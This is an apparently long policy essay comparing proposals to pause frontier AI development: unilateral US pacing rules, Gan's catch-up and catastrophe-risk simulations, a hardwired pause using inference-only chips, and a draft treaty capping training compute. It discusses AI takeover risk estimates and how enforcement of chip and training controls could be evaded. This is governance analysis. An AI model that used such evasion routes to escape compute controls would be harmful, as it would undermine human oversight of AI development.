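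Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own article a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They based their argument for shared standards on the catch-up objection. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes them as saying that progress should continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". They added that OpenAI had paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

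Like Pachocki, they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, describes problems with this measure. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The article also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. A conditional pause built on this measure would have the same weakness as the June proposal, because no company could tell whether its rivals had reached the limit.

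Amodei's law would be easier to check, at least inside the United States, if evaluators received the access that companies have promised. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi reads the first reason as an objection to a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound every relevant party.

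## A pause by the United States alone

The law that Amodei proposed would not bind Chinese laboratories. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative plans for slowing American companies without an agreement with China. The project would prefer an international agreement, which could gain years or even decades, and estimates that the United States alone can gain at most about a year. It still favours starting at home, because Washington needs nobody else's consent and could impose a simple version almost at once.

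### Four ways to slow American companies

The simplest option is a full pause, in which the government would require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. They could not train new models but could keep earning money from existing ones. Engineers could still make those models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data for later. The AI Futures Project treats the full pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

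Compute floors would let some research continue. For example, a company would have to give at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise a friendly customer could use its compute to produce training material and pass it back to the company.

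The safety floor is hard to audit because, as Belrose points out, safety and capability research overlap. The AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies would probably keep their best algorithms out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to frontier models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused the compute, and raising it once the system works.

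The nine-month minimum age for models used in AI research would have little effect until AI contributes a lot to research, and a large effect after that. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research can therefore accept the rule without expecting it to slow research much. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research. The recommendation is to adopt either this limit or the compute floors, but not both.

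They consider a cap on assessed risk the best option if the government can run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1% a month. The cap would let companies advance when they have good evidence of safety, and it would reward them for choosing slower but safer methods.

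The 1% cap comes from a worked example. The assessors expect that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during this period at 75%, and think the cap could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk is about 42%. Over 30 months, it would be about 60%.

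The AI Futures Project admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The risk assessment would also rest on judgement, so companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are cruder, but auditors can count chips, and the same shares apply to everyone.

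### Why a six-month lead could take a year to close

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because China would slow down as it ran out of American models and algorithms to copy.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put this into a formula. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the follower two sources of progress. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. So:

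follower's speed = a + δG

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, quickly at first and more slowly as G falls. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, so u = δG₀/a. Solving for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

The raw lead is the number of months the follower would need at its original speed. This is the gap divided by that speed:

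raw lead = G₀ / (a + δG₀) = u / (δ(1 + u))

Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead removes δ and leaves a formula in u alone:

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio of catch-up time to the original lead approaches 1 as u approaches zero, so without diffusion a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio rises with u. If u is 3.9, diffusion initially brings the follower 3.9 times as much progress as its own research. The ratio is then 4.9 × ln(4.9) / 3.9, or about 2, so the follower takes about 12 months to close a six-month lead. It closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six, slowing to about a fifth of its original speed by the end.

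Gan did not derive the 12 months from data. He took the figure from the AI Futures Project and calculated how important diffusion would have to be to produce it:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time | u | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% |

The two estimates are therefore compatible under the formula, but either could be wrong, because nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. If the true share were half, u would be 1 and a six-month lead would last about eight months after a halt. A year-long pause would then outlast the lead by about four months.

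A country can also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy. In the example above, a leader that slowed to a quarter of its former speed would stay ahead indefinitely. But the gap would shrink towards about 6% of its original size, and if the leader then had to stop completely, it would have only about six weeks to react before the follower caught up.

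Gan also runs a fuller simulation in which compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. In it, the leader can stay ahead by using about 0.86% of its compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project's compute floors leave 5% for this work, well above that minimum.

### What a year's pause could achieve

The same simulation estimates the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Part of the risk comes from using a model of a given capability, and it grows with each month of use. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks, for present and later models.

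If the United States and China race from the Automated Coder onwards, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the United States, as the leader, pauses alone for 12 months, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. In this comparison, China's refusal to pause raises the risk by only two percentage points. However, a mutual pause can last longer. A 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7% if both countries comply, whereas a unilateral pause of more than 12 months lets China overtake the United States.

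These results depend heavily on what the leader does with its compute during the pause. The 29% chance of catastrophe assumes that all the compute previously spent on capability research moves to safety research. If the leader gives all its compute to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's full pause, the chance is 71%, not far below the 80% in a race. The AI Futures Project would like to include safety research in a full pause, but worries that companies would use it as cover for capability work. Judging by Gan's figures, leaving out safety research would give up most of the benefit.

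Gan's main results depend even more on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the development period, for example because the winner then prevents a catastrophe in the other country. If the winner can't do this and both programmes run to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and 94% after a unilateral pause with safety research.

Sharing safety research helps in that case. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the 94% would fall to 47%. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety work, mainly to stop cheating, and this reduction is another reason for the requirement.

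Gan presents his numbers as a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. The 18-month period, the 75% risk at full speed, the follower's lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumed that half the danger comes from using models and half from advancing them, and that Chinese safety research would build up knowledge half as fast as American research. He also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute, would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. He therefore assumed that a year's delay helps greatly, so the 29% isn't independent evidence that it does.

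The leader benefits less from pausing in a slower scenario. If going from the Automated Coder to expert-beating AI takes 36 months at full speed, a unilateral pause at the best possible moment reduces the chance of catastrophe from 87% in a race to 49%. This reduction depends on the same assumption about safety research.

### Domestic rules that raise the global risk

Gan's most awkward finding for the AI Futures Project concerns the option it considers ideal. Looking only at the leader's own models, a monthly risk cap reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a limit on the models used for AI research reduces it to 68%. With a rival racing alongside, both rules make the world as a whole less safe than having no rule at all:

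| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | If both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all compute given to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps compute floors (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 86% |
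| Limits the age of models used for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps under a monthly risk cap | 97% | 99% |

The two rules that backfire, the cap and the age limit, slow the leader mostly near the end of the period, when models are most capable and each month carries the most risk. The follower then comes close to the leader at a high level of capability but with less safety knowledge, and both countries run dangerous systems at the same time. The follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the cap and 36 under the age limit. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period and do much better.

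The AI Futures Project had recommended the opposite timing. It criticises compute floors because most of the extra time they gain comes at low capability levels, and it wants companies to slow down late, when more capable AI can help with alignment. That advice makes sense if the rival also slows down or stays far behind, but in Gan's simulation the rival does neither. The simulated leader also follows its rule whatever the rival does, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax the risk cap if China accelerated. An adjustable cap might avoid the worst result, but it would permit more risk when competition was closest.

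The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) examines whether a government can limit both risk and delay. Gan treats the lead over a rival as a deadline, so that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. In his scenario, the final model without any protection would carry about 57 times the monthly risk cap, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all compute devoted to safety, so the work would take at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both limits.

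The real requirement is somewhat higher, because a company also needs compute to develop its models. Gan suggests that a laboratory first put all its compute into safety research and then repeat the development path it would otherwise have followed. In his scenario compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory starting a year late could do this with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. This plan does not require monthly risk assessments, but the regulator must know in advance roughly how productive safety research is.

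### Illegal and foreign laboratories

An American pause would also fail to reach some developers outside China. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would train their models remotely on hardware abroad. She also expected researchers to leave for foreign companies, and foreign governments to encourage investment in AI to get ahead while they could. She thought the illegal and foreign laboratories would be less careful than the companies that had paused.

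Her prediction assumes that the pause does not cover hardware. She thought governments would find it politically difficult to restrict chips, because consumer electronics and many kinds of business and science use them too. The AI Futures Project's four options have the same gap, since they control what American companies do with their chips but do not limit who else can buy chips. The project does recommend early steps to prevent large amounts of compute from building up outside any future agreement.

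Limits on chip sales and rentals would make displacement much harder, at least for frontier models. If GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 chips, as Fithian estimates, an illegal laboratory would have to rent an enormous data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, most AI chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records could help investigators find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips under an agreement in which the United States and China both cooperate. Acting alone, the United States could monitor data centres at home and set conditions on exports, but it could not inspect data centres in China.

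Displacement could help a foreign laboratory even if it does not train a frontier model from scratch. If researchers and investment moved to China, they would raise *a*, the follower's own research speed in Gan's formula. Doubling *a* in the six-month example would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. Chip controls have the opposite effect, but in Gan's fuller simulation, cutting the follower's own research speed by 25% adds only about six weeks to the catch-up time. Controls matter more if China would otherwise match American compute. A follower six months behind, with equal compute and no diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. Anthropic has similarly warned that China could use American compute to catch up or even overtake.

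Belrose also expected enforcement to become harder over time as chips became cheaper and smaller. Computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021, and from this trend she calculated that AI systems would become at least 16 times faster in ten years. At the same rate, they would become about 32% faster in one year. This part of her argument is strong against a ten-year pause but weak against a unilateral one, which the rival's progress would limit to about a year anyway.

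Secret work inside American companies is easier to address. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with employees, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how companies use their compute, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access. A researcher who wanted to continue frontier work in secret would need a large cluster, and everyone involved would have to keep quiet.

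### Using up the lead too early

A critic can accept that the United States has about a year to spare and still object to using it now. Astral Codex Ten describes the simplest version of this objection, which is that a pause by the United States alone would change nothing except that China would have caught up. This leaves out any safety research done during the pause, but it is correct that the lead would be gone.

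In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe (2025) argued that it was rational to wait to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every field) until people were far more confident of its safety. Carl Shulman, who writes on AI risk, replied that the closer the race between countries is when very powerful AI arrives, the less slack anyone has for work such as alignment. He argued that an early American slowdown would tighten the race and leave less room to pause when it counts. He supports an international agreement, but compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once while Russia and China kept theirs. He also asked advocates to consider that a campaign might win an American pause and never get the treaty.

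Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways Shulman could be wrong. China might gain so large a lead that it had more slack than anyone before. It might feel less need to hurry and decide to pause too, which the AI Futures Project also considers possible. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman thought the first two less likely. He accepted that the third was partly true, but replied that the gap would still close and that most of the slowing would come early, when it matters less.

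Gan's formula is consistent with both of them on this last point. In the six-month example, the follower slows by four-fifths when the leader halts, but the gap still closes. The gap shrinks whenever the United States goes slower than its original speed. The remaining disagreement is about when a month of delay is most useful.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about starting today, which some think would clearly help and others think would have a neutral or weakly positive effect. Waiting is risky because the government might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after companies had passed a more dangerous one. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, thinks that timing a pause perfectly is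 unrealistic and that trying to do so makes agreement harder.

In Gan's simulation, the best date to start a unilateral pause depends on how fast AI develops. If the period after the Automated Coder takes 18 months at full speed, a pause does the most good at the start of that period. If it takes 36 months, the best start is nearly 15 months in, which supports Shulman's advice to save the lead. The simulation begins at the Automated Coder, so it can't show whether an earlier pause would be better or worse than either.

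The AI Futures Project's strongest reply to Shulman is that China could steal what American companies build. The companies, it says, are far from being able to protect their models against a hostile state. If they race to superhuman AI with such weak security, China could steal it soon after they build it, and their lead would disappear when it mattered most. If they instead slowed down while improving their security as fast as possible, the United States might reach superhuman AI with a larger lead than it would by racing.

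In Gan's simulation, halving diffusion from the leader to the follower lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds only about 1.3 months. Better security, which would slow diffusion, could therefore give the leader more time than tighter chip controls, though Gan did not model the cost or feasibility of either.

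For the reply to work, security would have to improve quickly, because the pause lasts only about a year. The AI Futures Project does not estimate how much companies could improve security in that time. Better protection of the weights would also not stop diffusion through published research or through distillation of models that anyone can pay to use. The government could require better security without a pause, but a pause would also keep companies from building more capable models for China to steal while their defences were still weak.

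## A ten-year halt to training enforced through chip design

A pause by the United States alone can last about a year before China catches up, while the hardwired pause would bind both countries for about ten years. More than two dozen researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. They want to change what the world's AI chips can do so that governments would depend less on companies' promises. Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus and wrote the article for Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

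Under the plan, governments would first stop the manufacture of training-capable chips, such as the Nvidia chips in the Stargate data centre in Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but cannot practically train new ones. Designers could also make the chips run only approved models that had passed safety standards. Once factories had produced enough of the new chips, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. To enforce the plan, governments would rely on the small number of companies that supply the chip industry.

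The restriction would apply to AI systems as well as to people. Holliday thinks inference-only chips would rule out recursive self-improvement through training, because a model capable of designing its successor would have no hardware to train it on.

### What makes a chip unfit for training

At inference, a chip passes the user's text through the network layer by layer and predicts what comes next. Training begins the same way, but the chip must then work backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, which requires keeping many intermediate results in memory. It then changes the weights. When thousands of chips share the job, they must keep combining their corrections. A chip designer can try to block the backward calculation, the weight changes or the exchange between chips.

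The most thorough way to prevent a chip from training models is to fix one model's weights permanently in the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes such a chip, the HC1, built by the Toronto start-up Taalas. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and cannot run any other model. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody has published independent tests. Frontier models are far larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and at the same density a model with a trillion parameters would fill about 125 of these chips.

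The HC1 does have some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and load it onto the chip. Developers could use adapters to correct faults they found after the factory etched the weights, but owners could also use them to change an approved model, so regulators would have to approve adapters too.

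Chips built for a single model have had a limited market because new frontier models quickly replace old ones. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect a pause to make these chips more attractive, since customers would use the same models for years.

A licence is a more flexible restriction. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through a chip so that the chip stops working without a valid licence. A later version might limit each licence to particular model weights and require several independent parties to agree before a chip could run them. The United States and China could then each hold a veto. But the chip would still be physically able to train models, so the pause would depend on nobody breaking the blocks or stealing the licensing keys. A fault in the blocks could also stop legitimate work.

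Slowing the connections between chips is less promising. One such proposal would let chips within an approved group exchange data quickly but keep their connections to all other chips slow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are tiny by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly. Nobody has published an analysis of how slow the connections would need to be to prevent frontier training while still allowing scientific computing.

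Today's inference chips would not be good enough for the plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Amazon's Inferentia, which is sold for inference but could probably be adapted for training without much effort. Other existing chips may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. The paper estimates that suitable inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop and rates their feasibility as medium. People would also try hard to get around the limits of any new design.

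### The firms that governments would need to control

Governments could also control production through suppliers other than TSMC, ASML and the makers of high-bandwidth memory. ASML gets the mirrors for its extreme-ultraviolet machines from a single German company, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. Shipping one ASML machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so smuggling one would be difficult.

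A shortage of any one of many other inputs could also stop production, even at factories much further along the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD estimates that making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

Far more companies design AI chips than manufacture them. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei all have their own designs, so inspecting the factories would be easier than supervising every designer. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now*, which favours stopping chip production altogether, similarly argues that chip factories are hard to hide, while data centres are easy to hide. It is doubtful that a data centre large enough to train a frontier model would be easy to hide, but a factory is probably still harder.

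If suppliers refused to sell new machines, a factory that already had them could keep making chips for a while. It would need the supplier's engineers, spare parts and frequent adjustments, so its output would probably decline, but it might make many chips first. Governments could not simply cut off this support, because the same factories would make the permitted inference-only chips. They could instead make suppliers serve only factories that admit inspectors, who would have to establish that every chip leaving the factory had an approved design. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that this monitoring would have to be strict.

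### When a pause creates a compute overhang

The hardwired pause differs most from a training-only pause in what happens to the stock of chips. Suppose that installed compute doubles every six months, as in one of Gan's simulations. If a pause stops training but leaves chip production free, the compute available after *t* months is:

compute after the pause = compute before the pause × 2^(t/6)

Developers' compute doubles every six months during the pause, so they have 4 times as much after a year and 16 times as much after two years. When the pause ends, they can use all of it at once. A company might go straight from its last model to a training run 16 times larger, with no intermediate models to learn from.

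Developers would have 16 times as much compute after two years with or without a pause, so a pause would not put them ahead of where they would have been. Without one, though, they would have used the added compute along the way. The harm comes from the sudden jump when the pause ends, and it grows with the length of the pause. The objection is therefore weak against the open letter's six-month halt, which would have allowed one doubling of compute, but strong against a training-only pause of several years.

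Even then, compute might grow more slowly than in this example. Companies buy chips partly to train new models, so they would have less reason to buy them during a ban on training. But demand for inference would continue, and a company that knew when the pause would end might buy chips in preparation. An overhang is therefore more likely with a fixed end date than with exit conditions whose timing nobody can predict.

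Stopping the production of training-capable chips removes this growth, but it leaves the chips made before the pause. Developers could therefore end the pause with more training compute than they had at the start. A company that had used a third of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers could move the customers to inference-only chips during the pause, then triple the size of its largest training run on the day the pause ended. Phasing out the old chips prevents this.

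Algorithmic progress adds to the jump. The table shows how much training developers could do when the pause ended, as a multiple of what they could have done at the start with the whole original stock of chips. The figures are based on the estimate, used by Scher and colleagues, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. In the last column, governments retire a fifth of the original chips each year.

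| Length of pause | Training stops, chip production continues: chips alone | The same, with better algorithms | Production stops, old chips remain, with better algorithms | Production stops, old chips retired over five years, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 4 | 12 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 16 | 144 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | about 249,000 | 243 | 0 |

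The figures for long pauses are too high to be forecasts, because neither trend is likely to continue unchanged through a long pause. Researchers test new training methods by training models, so a pause that removed the necessary chips would also slow algorithmic progress. Still, the table shows that halting production without retiring old chips would leave a large overhang after a pause that lasted for years. A full phase-out would remove that overhang, but whoever next obtained training chips could still use the better methods. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts algorithm research partly for this reason.

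Factories could also switch back to training-capable chips. If compute had been doubling every six months, three-quarters of the chips in existence when the pause began would have been less than a year old. At the production rate of the year before the pause, factories would need about 16 months to rebuild the original stock, or less if they had expanded to make inference-only chips. Because the chips would arrive gradually, governments could watch the stock grow and limit sales while researchers examined each new model. A controlled restart would therefore be closer to ordinary progress than to a sudden jump.

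The halt also depends on how poorly inference-only chips train models. If they were a hundredth as efficient at training as training chips, a company with 100 times as many of them could match the training chips in raw computation. A stock of inference-only chips that doubled every six months would grow a hundredfold in about three years and four months, and the overhang would then return through chips that the pause allowed. This could not happen with chips that have weights etched into the silicon, but chips that are merely bad at training would have to be extremely inefficient at it to remain safe for ten years.

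### Evidence from other technologies

The overhang argument has little historical support. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considered whether other technologies had shown an overhang, and its short answer was "No."

One reader of the analysis suggested that AI could be different because its progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper while frontier developers paused. In many technologies, progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up during a pause that could speed progress afterwards. If the reader is right, the lack of precedents for an overhang is weak evidence about a training-only pause. An overhang needs an input that keeps accumulating during the pause and that developers can use immediately afterwards. The hardwired pause would stop training chips from accumulating, so the comparison with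 other technologies is more reassuring for this design.

The 2026 pauses were also too short to provide much evidence. If compute doubles every six months, OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have left it with about 5% more compute than at the start, and Anthropic's six-week delay would leave it with about 17% more. Differences that small would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between successive models, so nobody has yet observed what happens after a pause long enough to produce a large overhang.

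### How long the pause could last

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that the world could sustain the pause for a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They concede that inspectors might never detect someone training a small model on one computer. But they estimate that going significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to convince the world that those chips were being used for something like paid inference.

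At the start of a pause, a secret project that could overtake the leaders would need an implausibly large share of any country's chips. Fithian compares this with emptying the Louvre of its entire Renaissance collection, as opposed to stealing one painting. He also says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a training run needs. *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which inspectors can no longer catch a training run. Suppose that a forbidden run needs 300,000 chips when the pause begins and that inspectors can find any hidden group of more than 10,000. The run falls below that size once algorithms are 30 times more efficient, which takes about three years if efficiency triples each year. For the same inspectors to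 enforce a ten-year pause, efficiency could grow by no more than about 40% a year.

Belrose argued that enforcement becomes harder each year because computing power gets cheaper and algorithms improve. The hardwired pause would slow the first of these trends. Inference-only chips could keep improving, but nobody could legally make better training chips, so evaders would depend on ageing hardware that governments were removing from circulation. As the legal uses for old chips disappeared, inspectors could also treat smaller groups of them as suspicious. A ten-year pause may therefore be possible, but that depends on how quickly algorithms and inspection improve, which is uncertain, so governments would need to be able to shorten the pause or tighten the rules.

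### The years before the new chips arrive

Inference-only chips cannot enforce the halt until factories have made them in large numbers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace older accelerators. In the worked example, if governments let factories keep making training-capable chips during the wait, the stock would quadruple in one year and grow 256-fold in four. Governments would then have to trace and retire all of those chips.

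Stopping production at once, as the plan proposes, avoids this growth but creates a shortage. Customers would have to share the existing chips until replacements arrived. Frontier training would also stop, so companies could use their training chips to serve customers, which would reduce the shortage for a while. Inference would still grow more slowly than it otherwise would. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday address the complaint that their plan would slow AI and reply that this is its purpose.

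During these years the pause would depend on checking old chips. Fithian expects most of them to be traceable because they are expensive. Manufacturers and sellers keep records of them, and American businesses report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks that governments could introduce within about a year. Some would locate chips, and others would identify who uses them and whether the use is prohibited. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for American export controls but think they could also help to monitor an international agreement.

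A chip's location does not reveal whether it is training a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes several possible ways to limit training, such as wiping a chip's memory every few minutes. This would disrupt a training run, which has to carry its updated weights from one step to the next, but short inference jobs could continue. The post's author knew of no prototype good enough to slow training substantially. Fithian also says the tools are unfinished, but argues that they need not be perfect if a dangerous violation takes more than 100,000 chips.

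The plan's main weakness therefore changes over time. In the early years, governments would have to check many old chips with unfinished tools, though cheating would require a huge project. Towards the end, most training chips would be gone, but far fewer might be enough to cheat.

### Cooperation between states

The United States, China, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan all control important parts of the chip supply chain or large numbers of chips. Germany and the Netherlands could delay a country that wanted to continue training, but they could not stop the United States or China indefinitely. Fithian says China has come closest to having the whole supply chain within its borders, but it can make only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components. He thinks a superpower that openly refused to pause could be "slowed down a lot", and that an attempt to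 build a complete supply chain would be hard to hide from determined intelligence agencies.

The plan assumes that the American and Chinese governments will both want a pause for the full ten years and will keep to it as long as each can verify that the other does. The worry that a rival would catch up is therefore a doubt about whether the two governments would sign and comply, not an objection to the plan's terms. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, but that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could change opinion quickly.

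A unilateral American pause might be the first step. Holliday thinks it could make China more interested in an agreement. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. But as Shulman warned, the United States could give up part of its lead and get no agreement.

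Governments that signed could still be tempted to leave. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday answer that the two countries are in a repeated game, where a state that cheats gains once but loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round. With good monitoring, those losses can outweigh the gain. They cite the containment of nuclear weapons as a reason to try. The argument is weaker if a country could win a permanent advantage from a single breakout, because there might be no later rounds in which to punish it. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday worry that policymakers may lack the patience to cooperate for so long, and that the pause might fail if the initial count of chips missed too many.

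### Effects on science and industry

People and businesses could still use approved models, so the economy would keep the benefits of existing AI but lose any gains from better models. That loss could be largest in fields where scientists train their own models, because a ban on manufacturing training chips would eventually affect those scientists as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The plan would create "scientific preserves", where researchers, including safety researchers, could use training-capable chips under international supervision for declared and transparent work. But the preserves would keep some of the chips that the plan removes everywhere else. If a preserve were large enough for frontier-scale experiments, its host government could seize it and gain a training cluster. Several smaller preserves would reduce that danger but limit the experiments scientists could run. Someone would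 also have to decide which projects qualified, which could delay research.

The freeze would benefit companies that already had approved frontier models, because no new competitor could train a better one and factories would build chips around the approved models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that these developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments prevented them from exploiting their position. For ten years, regulators might have to control the prices of firms whose products much of the economy had come to depend on, or require those firms to license their models to others.

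## A treaty that caps training, chips and research

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 aims to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. Factories would keep making AI chips and companies would keep running existing models on them. Inspectors would count the chips and check how their owners use them. Governments would also ban research that makes training cheaper. The hardwired pause, by contrast, would remove the chips that can train frontier models but leave researchers free to look for better training methods.

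### Who would join and what they could train

The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, and either country could veto its decisions. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

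Other states would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members. The treaty could not work without TSMC's factories, but Taiwan's disputed status would make it hard for Taiwan to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

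They want nearly every country to join because they expect partial pauses to be short. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before a third country caught up.

The treaty would limit training by the total number of operations, with a separate limit for models that already exist:

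| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, when retraining a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Some models that anyone could download in 2025 took more compute to train than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took at least 290 million chip-hours. If each chip worked only as fast as an Nvidia H100, roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, that comes to about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do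 before training it. They set the limit low because they don't know how much training compute is dangerous, and to leave room for better algorithms.

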